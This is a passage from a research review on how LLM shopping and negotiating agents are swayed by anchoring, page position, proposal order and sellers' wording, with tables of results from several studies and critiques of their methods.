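Takenami and colleagues also tried two reasoning models as buyers, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ, which was developed from Qwen2.5. They kept the seller the same within each comparison. The table shows how much utility each buyer lost relative to its own result against an ordinary seller.

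| Buyer | Seller | Loss when unwarned | Loss when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5 with or without the warning. o1 resisted better than GPT-4o when warned, but lost as much as GPT-4o without the warning.

Even so, o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, because it already bargained better against an ordinary seller, scoring 0.21 compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o. Better bargaining is different from resistance to anchoring, but the two are easy to confuse in the study's individual dialogues. In one example, the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment, and a warned GPT-4o settled at $2,400 while a warned o1 settled at $1,950. o1 would probably have paid less after a lower opening too, so the $450 difference doesn't measure how much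 the opening changed the price either model paid.

### Openings that predict the final price

Other researchers have let sellers choose their own opening prices and tested whether higher openings go with higher final prices. The design comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test platform called NegotiationArena. In its sale game, the seller makes the first offer. Only the seller knows what the item cost to produce, and only the buyer knows what it is worth to them. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 games against itself, drawing the cost at random between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between opening and final price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that higher openings always went with higher final prices.

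They also noticed a habit that would produce such a link. Both sides tended to propose a price close to the midpoint of the last two proposals. Suppose the seller opens at 50, the buyer counters with 35, and each later proposal is exactly the midpoint of the previous two. The proposals then run 42.5, 38.75, 40.6 and converge on 40. If the seller opens at 65 and the buyer still counters with 35, they converge on 45. Under this rule, the final price rises by a third of whatever the seller adds to its opening offer, even if the seller gives the buyer no reason to pay more.

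GPT-4 also sometimes offered more than the seller had asked for. When Bianchi and colleagues gave the buyer a value about ten times the seller's cost, it did this in response to the seller's opening offer 41% of the time, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. This is a plainer mistake than paying more after a high demand, which a buyer may have good reasons to do.

In December 2025, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the 100 games with newer models. They put each price on a scale that runs from the seller's cost, at 0, to the buyer's value, at 1:

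normalised price = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's value − seller's cost)

The correlation between normalised opening offers and normalised final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed high when Ríos and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. From the lowest temperature tested to the highest, Claude's correlation went from 0.71 to 0.90 and Gemini's from 0.90 to 0.92. They conclude that better general reasoning has not removed anchoring.

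These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look, because the same cost and value are used to normalise both prices. If every seller opened at 55 and every sale closed at 50, whatever the cost and value, the opening would explain nothing, since it would never change. But with a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the normalised opening would be 0.875 and the normalised final price 0.75, while with a cost of 40 and a value of 80 they would be 0.375 and 0.25. If costs and values were drawn as in the experiment, the correlation between the normalised prices would be above 0.9. Bianchi and colleagues' 2024 figure has a simpler problem, which is that a seller with higher costs will tend to open higher and also hold out for more, so the two prices would rise together even if no buyer were anchored.

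Ríos and colleagues found that model sellers with widely different costs opened at a few round numbers, especially 50 and other multiples of 5. They call this semantic anchoring and warn that predictable openings could be exploited. Buyers can also infer less about a seller's cost from a round opening. In the paper's plots, final prices lie close to the openings, so many buyers got little or no reduction. This may be as much because buyers readily accept the first proposal as because the opening influenced their judgement.

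### Payoff gaps between models

Ríos and colleagues also had six models play one another, with a cost of 40 for the seller and a value of 60 for the buyer. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to come out ahead of its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and GPT-4.1 did much better, although the two have similar scores on general benchmarks.

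Whether the buyer or the seller gained more also depended on the surplus, which is the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played itself, the seller did better until the surplus reached about 50, and beyond that the buyer did better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. Ríos and colleagues think that each model has its own internal valuation of the item. A more mundane explanation is that the seller can't see the buyer's value. If the seller opens at about the same price however much the buyer values the item, most of any extra surplus goes to the buyer.

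The largest difference came in a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if they never agree. As proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 out of 100. In a third game, where the players trade two goods, Gemini 2.5 Pro again did better than the others when it moved first.

Ríos and colleagues describe this as stronger models exploiting weaker ones. This section uses "exploiting" more narrowly, to mean taking advantage of inconsistent choices. A model that accepts 17 out of 100 rather than risk getting nothing may do so every time, which would be consistent.

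### When a buyer should respond to an opening offer

A buyer may have good reason to pay more after a higher opening offer. Suppose half of all bicycle sellers would accept $60 and the other half won't accept less than $90. A quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second open at $150. Three in four sellers who open at $150 therefore won't accept less than $90, so a buyer who hears that price should expect to pay more than one who doesn't.

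This reasoning holds only while the two groups behave differently. Once the $60 sellers learn that opening at $150 gets them a higher price, they will all do it. If the $90 sellers do the same, the opening no longer distinguishes the two groups, and the chance that a seller has the $90 limit goes back to one in two. A buyer that still pays more because of the $150 is now being exploited. Whether it is reasonable to pay more after a high opening therefore depends on the market. An agent that learned this response from human bargaining may overpay in a market full of sellers who know about anchoring.

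Takenami and colleagues' anchored sellers were like those in the second market: they had the same targets as the ordinary sellers and opened higher only because the prompt told them to. An unwarned buyer couldn't know that. A warned buyer did know, and still paid more than it would have paid an ordinary seller, except when QwQ was the buyer. This is the study's best evidence of a bias, but tougher bargaining could also have raised the price, even with an unbiased buyer. The prompt told the seller to use anchoring to gain an advantage, which may have made it tougher throughout the negotiation, as its small first concession on the apartment suggests.

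In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the opening price. They set the first price of a camera themselves, at either $550 or $520, and tested three old Gemini models as buyers.

| Buyer | Average price after $550 | Average price after $520 | Share of the extra $30 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 42% |
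| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 18% |

The shares are close to the one-third that splitting the difference would give. Because the researchers chose the openings, a seller's costs or temperament can't have caused both the high opening and the high final price. But the buyers didn't know where the opening price came from, so they may still have treated it as evidence about the camera or the seller.

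A much larger study from August 2026 suggests that private information alone can strongly link an opening offer to the final deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, bargain over supply contracts that set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and final offers was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment. When the seller opened, the correlations were 0.164 for quantity and 0.381 for payment.

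The difference in what buyers and sellers knew explains such a large drop better than anchoring alone, since the first offer comes equally early whoever makes it. Buyers opened at about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, and the final contract also had to reflect demand. Sellers, who knew only the average, opened at about 60 units.

The comparison is imperfect because sellers' openings clustered around one number, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything. Quantity also differs from price in that both sides gain by getting it right. The remaining correlation of 0.381 for payments could reflect some anchoring. Still, opening first gave neither side much of an advantage. Buyers received 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

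### Anchors that carry no information

None of these bargaining studies drew the opening price at random and told the buyer it was random. Doing so would have left the buyer no good reason to respond to that price. A clean test would also need a seller that follows the same plan whatever the opening price was. In the closest tests of recent models, the models make estimates instead of bargaining over prices.

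In November 2026, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions with numerical answers. Before answering, the model saw a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described it either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. Jhang measured the pull of the number with this index:

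index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] ÷ [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the true answer is 120, the two numbers are 180 and 80. A model that repeats whichever number it saw scores 1, and a model that gives the same estimate after seeing either number scores 0. With random numbers, Qwen3-8B, a small model running without extended reasoning, scored about 0.95. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small scores.

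The strong models' results may reflect knowledge more than resistance to anchoring, because a model that can already answer correctly doesn't need a hint, random or not. Jhang found this problem in preliminary screening of GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and therefore dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. A buyer in a negotiation, by contrast, can't look up the lowest price a seller will accept.

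Anchoring is easier to find when models make a judgement than when they recall a fact. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on managerial decisions in October 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each decision came in two versions that differed only by a number meant to be irrelevant, and the models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale. All seven models shifted their answers towards the number, by an average of 16% of the scale's length. The shift ranged from 11% for the thinking version of Qwen3 to 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking.

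More reasoning did not reduce the shift, which is evidence against concluding from QwQ's good result that reasoning helps in general. But the test had only five anchoring questions, and some models reasoned little. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments), however many Kraishan allowed. Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the shift on all five questions, but by an average of only 1.5% of the scale, which could be chance.

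Confidence may explain why the two tests differ. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were swayed when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. If that also holds in bargaining, a seller's opening offer should influence a buying agent least on goods with well-known prices and most on used or one-off items, where the agent has little else to go by.

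## The order in which products and offers appear

Most online purchases are made at fixed prices, so an agent chooses among the products displayed instead of negotiating. The shop decides the order in which the products appear, and many shops sell the best positions to advertisers. If an agent favours products in one part of the page, the shop and its advertisers gain some influence over what the principal buys.

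### A mock shop with a shuffled page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents in August and September 2025 in ACES, a mock online shop that the researchers could rearrange. Its page shows eight products in two rows of four, with their pictures, titles, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

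The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products, changed the prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and gave some products badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because product positions were random, any link between position and purchase had to come from the agent. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, which they considered too slow for shopping.

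They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices among several options. It gives each product a score:

score = row effect + column effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The product effect covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. The chance that the agent chooses a product is:

probability = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all eight products

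The table uses the August coefficients to show how often each model would choose the product in each position if all eight products were equally good. Without any position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
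| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The top left corner was by far the best position for selling to GPT-4.1, but slightly worse than average for selling to Claude Sonnet 4.

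### Position as a price

Position and price both feed into the same score, so one can be converted into the other. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a top-row coefficient of 0.659 and a log-price coefficient of −1.957. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 0.659 to its score, and multiplying its price by m adds −1.957 × ln(m). The two cancel out when:

ln(m) = 0.659 ÷ 1.957 ≈ 0.337, so m ≈ 1.40

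A lamp priced at $28 in the top row therefore scores the same as it would at $20 in the bottom row. If its seller charged the extra $8 without losing sales, the $8 would count as exploitation, because the lamp's position on the page should not matter to the principal. In August, the top row was worth 17% of the price for Gemini, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 113% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The two largest figures are extrapolations. About 95% of the random price changes left a product between 0.56 and 1.8 times its original price, so the agents rarely saw a price double. The conversion also depends on how strongly price affects a model's choices. If the effect is weak, everything else appears to be worth a lot of money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which converts sales cues into prices in a similar way, gives the same warning.

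A seller who buys a place in the top row may not get its full value, because shops usually label paid places. Sellers would have had to cut prices by 8% to 14% to offset the effect of the "Sponsored" badge. For Gemini in August, a sponsored place in the top row was worth only about 4% more than an unlabelled place below it.

### Identical products at different prices

The conversion doesn't mean an agent would pay $28 for a lamp when the same lamp was listed for $20 further down the page. Allouah and colleagues tested that kind of choice separately, with eight listings that were identical except for price. In some trials, one listing was slightly cheaper than the rest. In others, all eight prices were random, with a standard deviation of $0.30 or 20% of the average price. The table shows how often each model failed to pick the cheapest listing.

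| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | Random prices, small spread | Random prices, large spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
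| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The formula fitted to the shuffled pages predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose an item 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones only about 27% of the time, even in the best place on the page. It actually chose that item in 99.5% of trials. Position matters much less when one product is plainly the best. It probably matters most when products differ in several ways and the agent has to weigh, say, a better rating against a lower price. Similarly, Payne's stories changed the models' choices when all the options had the same expected value.

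The price tests are also the study's clearest evidence that the models waste money, since paying more for an identical item is a mistake whatever the principal's tastes. The loss is small for the newer models. If the items cost $20 and one is 10% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wastes an average of 65 cents per purchase, GPT-4o about 14 cents and GPT-4.1 about 2 cents. When the models failed to choose the cheaper item, they sometimes explained that all the products were identical or that the lower price was a display error. Sometimes they named the cheapest item but chose another without giving a reason.

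Newer model versions sometimes did worse than older ones. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

It is harder to show that the principal loses anything when the pages are shuffled. An agent that buys a different lamp when the page is rearranged is inconsistent, but the principal is no worse off if both lamps suit them equally well. The prompt's only criterion was that the product should suit a typical person, so the experiment gives no way to tell which lamp was the worse choice.

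### Instructions, plain lists and updates

Agents may have a good reason to favour the top of a page, because real shops often put popular or relevant products there. In September, the researchers removed this reason by telling the models not to be influenced by position. A further version added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." The table shows the resulting top-row coefficients, converted into prices by the same method as before.

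| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position had only a weak effect. Allouah and colleagues report a statistically significant change in position effects only for Gemini. Their standard errors suggest that the drop in Claude's top-row coefficient, from 1.250 to 1.039, was also not due to chance, but most of the top-row effect remained.

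The sentence about price had a much larger effect, mainly because it made the models three to six times as sensitive to price. The top-row coefficients of Claude and GPT-4.1 were still about half their original size, but a place in the top row was worth less money because a price increase now lost the seller many more sales.

The position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of eight products, the kind of data an agent might get by connecting directly to a shop's catalogue. Among equally good products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the first about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. For GPT-4.1, the advantage of first place over last disappeared when the prompt included both instructions.

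A model update can change these preferences. During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preview version slightly favoured the bottom row (top-row coefficient −0.071), but its replacement clearly favoured the top row (0.586). The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products and prices stayed the same.

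Gemini's position effect also grew between August and September, though the model's name stayed the same, so the value of being in the top row rose from 17% to 40% of the price. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same weeks. A seller who pays for a position that suits one model can't be sure how long the advantage will last.

### Descriptions rewritten by a selling agent

Sellers write their own product titles, even when they can't choose where their products appear on the page. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 act as its seller's agent. They gave the model a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales of all eight products over 200 trials, and asked it to suggest a more appealing title without inventing features. They then reran the same 200 shuffled pages with the new title.

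With the new title, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points for GPT-4.1. A few large gains account for much of these averages. The new title made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of category and buyer.

The largest gain with GPT-4.1 as the buyer was 21.8 points, for a leather desk mat sold as a mousepad. Its new title moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front and added "Large". The same edit led to a gain of 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini.

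These gains show that sellers can win sales from language-model buyers just by rewriting a title. It is unclear whether the buyers' principals lose as a result. The price didn't change, and a title that puts accurate information first may help an agent find a suitable product. Also, only one seller in the experiment rewrote its title, and if all eight did so, much of the advantage might disappear.

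### Position effects in later models

A later poster on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports that position effects still differ between models but does not give their sizes.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. The agents searched more extensively than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products lower down the list, but the effect was smaller. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle, a pattern not found in people. Position affected which product the agents chose mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort.

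All three models in the main tests of the 2025 experiments ran without extended reasoning, so the large position effects may apply mostly to agents that answer quickly. Ge and colleagues found a similar difference between models in simple gambles, where the order of the options barely affected the leading reasoning models.

Position effects still existed in October 2026, though. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that the shopping agents in its tests had a strong primacy bias, meaning they tended to favour whatever came first, and says that any test based on agents' choices has to control for this bias.

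### The first proposal in a market of agents

The order of offers can also depend on how quickly each business answers an agent's request for a quote. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market with language models on both sides. A customer's agent searches a directory, messages restaurants or building contractors, receives proposals and pays for one.

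Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as empanadas from a restaurant with parking. A purchase that lacks any of these is worth nothing to the customer, whose gain is:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the average is $10, a suitable meal at $9 gives the customer a gain of $11, while an unsuitable one at the same price gives a loss of $9. The researchers call the sum of all customers' gains consumer welfare.

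The first experiment used three identical businesses to test whether a business's place in the search results mattered. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three places. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had shown strong preferences in the mock shop. One likely reason for the difference is that the search returned only names and descriptions, and the agents could then talk to the businesses before buying.

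The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's summary of the study, gives these shares of purchases:

| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

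The lowest share for first proposals was 60%, for GPT-4.1 with contractors. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may come from only about 15 purchases.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering quickly gives a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Their test doesn't establish this, because they don't report any difference in price or quality between the competing proposals, and the businesses in the companion test of search position were identical. A customer who takes the first of several equal proposals saves time and gets an equally good deal. Also, an agent that pays before the second proposal arrives hasn't compared the two, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers the first.

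Stopping early can still cost an agent money, because the agent can't know that later proposals will be no better. Suppose three suitable restaurants would quote $18, $20 and $22, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first quote pays $20 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $18. The $2 difference is a loss from poor searching. It would be exploitation if a restaurant learned that agents don't wait, raised its price and made sure to answer first. The experiment didn't include businesses that did this.

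Another part of the study, in which each agent received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, suggests that favoring the first proposal did limited damage when the search worked well. If proposals arrived in random order, an agent that always took the first suitable one would do about as well as one choosing at random among suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than this, coming close to the best possible result, so they must have compared some offers, unless the cheaper businesses happened to answer first.

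### Longer search results and worse purchases

Consumer welfare fell when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results agents received from 3 to 100, in a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to the model at full reasoning effort. Microsoft reports that welfare fell from about 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1 and from about 1,700 to 1,350 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

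Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100 businesses and still did worse than it did with a short list. Most of the other models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the habit of accepting the first proposal contributes to the fall in welfare. With a longer list, an agent may contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes the first proposal it receives more likely to be a bad one. Their own results raise a difficulty for this hypothesis. In the figures Microsoft gives, GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, yet its customers lost the least from longer lists. Poor choices about which businesses to contact may explain more of the decline. An experimenter could separate the two causes by holding back every proposal until all the contacted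 businesses had replied. If welfare still fell as the list grew, the order in which proposals arrived could not be the reason.

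## Sellers' wording and what it is worth in money

Sellers who can't choose where a product appears can still choose the words that describe it. The rewritten titles that Allouah and colleagues tested increased sales at an unchanged price, but a gain in market share doesn't show how much more the seller could have charged. Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo measured that amount for single sentences in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 study.

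### Raising the price until a sentence stops working

The researchers wrote descriptions for six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers added one sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one description in a pair and asked a model which product it would recommend to a customer. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence to 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26% above the other product's price.

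At each price, the model saw each pair 24 times. The product with the sentence came first in half of these trials, and each product in the pair had the sentence equally often. This balancing kept a preference for the first option or for one of the brands from being mistaken for an effect of the sentence.

If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence when that product costs a fraction g more, then:

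price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

When one of two product descriptions included "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o chose that product every time at equal prices and half the time when it cost 12.9% more. If both products cost $100 and each would win half the sales without the sentence, a seller who added it could charge $112.90 and sell just as many, so the sentence is worth $12.90 per sale.

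The table gives GPT-4o's results for headphones, from July 2026. In the last row, the rival product's description included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
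| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

Six of the study's conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A test at equal prices alone would have made them look equally powerful. When the products were otherwise identical, GPT-4o almost always chose the one with the sentence about the serial number, but it stopped doing so once that product cost about $2 more than a $100 alternative.

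### New facts and new words for the same fact

Most of these sentences give the agent information. A product that 100,000 people have bought may well be better than one with no sales figure, so an agent that pays extra for it isn't contradicting itself. It may be overpaying or relying on a claim it can't check, but the experiment can't establish the right premium. GPT-4o also responded to the meaning of the sentence. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from coffee experts was worth 21.6%.

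Unlike the other wordings, the sentences about keeping and returning report the same fact. If 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, 1 out of 10 returns it. An agent wastes $20 of its principal's money if it pays $120 for a product that 9 out of 10 buyers "keep" when it could pay $100 for one that 1 out of 10 "returns". For coffee machines, GPT-4o still favoured the "keep" wording at the highest premium tested, 26%.

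Two other rewordings had almost no effect on GPT-4o: "25% of shoppers" versus "1 in 4 shoppers", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 versus 9.6 out of 10. Both only change the units. GPT-4o was affected when the wording switched from a good outcome to the matching bad one, the same kind of change as going from lives saved to lives lost.

The 22.3% needs careful interpretation because a price-equivalent is roughly the effect of a sentence divided by the model's sensitivity to price. In Buecheler and colleagues' fitted curves, each extra percentage point of price had about a tenth of the effect it had on two products with no added sentences. The statements about returns seem to have made GPT-4o give less weight to price. The wording itself didn't have an overwhelming effect, since the model chose the "keep" product only 72% of the time at equal prices.

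Wording can also change what the same facts are worth in a longer text. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 12 truthful versions of one full description, their price-equivalents ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. That is a difference of $5.70 on a $100 product, although this test used only one pair of products.

### How models differ

The next table shows price-equivalents for headphones in seven models. Jev, released in 2026, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The last column shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

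| Model | Best-seller claim, 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | "Keep" instead of "return" | Chose the dearer of two identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |
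| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

Being swayed by sales claims and being inconsistent are separate weaknesses. Llama 3.3 paid as much as GPT-4o for the best-seller claim but nothing for the "keep" wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 paid little for sales claims and more for the "keep" wording. Jev was unaffected by the "keep" wording, but at equal prices it chose a product rated 4.8 out of 5 over one rated 9.6 out of 10 only 21% of the time. Nova Micro's very large figures mostly reflect its insensitivity to price.

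These percentages are rough. The best-seller claim was worth 10% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another, and rephrasing the shopper's request changed some of GPT-4o's figures by up to 8 percentage points. The models also saw only two products at a time and could not read reviews or search other shops.

### Nudges in a game and in a web shop

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight older models with people in a game of choosing baskets. Each basket holds several kinds of prize. The player knows what each kind is worth but has to spend points to see how many of each kind a basket contains. A nudge is a change in how the options appear that steers the player without removing any options.

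In one version, the game offered a default basket. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it almost every time. Taking the default helped, because it was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o's earnings rose from 163 points to 180.

Another version of the game began by recommending a basket picked at random and revealing its largest count. People took the recommendation 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o earned 171 points without recommendations, about the same as people, but fewer than 160 with them, while people's earnings didn't fall. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them games played by people, did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. These results measure the loss from following a suggestion, but in points rather than money, and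 no seller gained from the suggestion.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, tested 17 models in a web shop. Each model was given two product pages in separate browser tabs and told to put the better product in the cart. A line under one product's title might call it a best seller, a limited edition or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent chose a product because of such a line, averaged over ten lines.

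| Chooser | Products with their own ratings and prices | Products with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 10 |
| People | 10 | not tested |

The human figure comes from 30 participants who each made 50 choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but only eight of the 17 models reacted more strongly than people to these lines. The other nine, including o3, reacted less.

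The much larger effects in the right-hand column are also less worrying than they look, because when two products have the same price and rating, it is sensible to choose the one that Wirecutter recommends. As in the gambles, wording mattered most when neither option had better numbers.

None of the ten lines simply reworded a fact from the other page, and some described a better deal, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". The experiment therefore shows how much weight agents give to such claims, but not that the agents contradict themselves. That weight depended heavily on what the agents were told about the user. In tests of six models, a note that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated their effect, while a note that the user valued them highly made the agents follow them nearly every time.

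### Praise for tools that cannot do the job

Agents also choose software tools, such as weather services and email senders, from directories where each provider writes its own listing. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise in a listing changes the agent's choice. The praise contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do. For a weather service, it read in part "The ideal weather forecast tool. A favorite among developers." Wang used neutral filler to keep the two listings in each pair about equally long, and showed each pair in both orders.

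Four phrases of praise, used together, raised the praised tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini, both small models. That is a gain of 43 percentage points for each. A useful fact that the agent could have checked, such as the resolution of the forecast, raised the share by 28 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 40 for GPT-5.4-mini.

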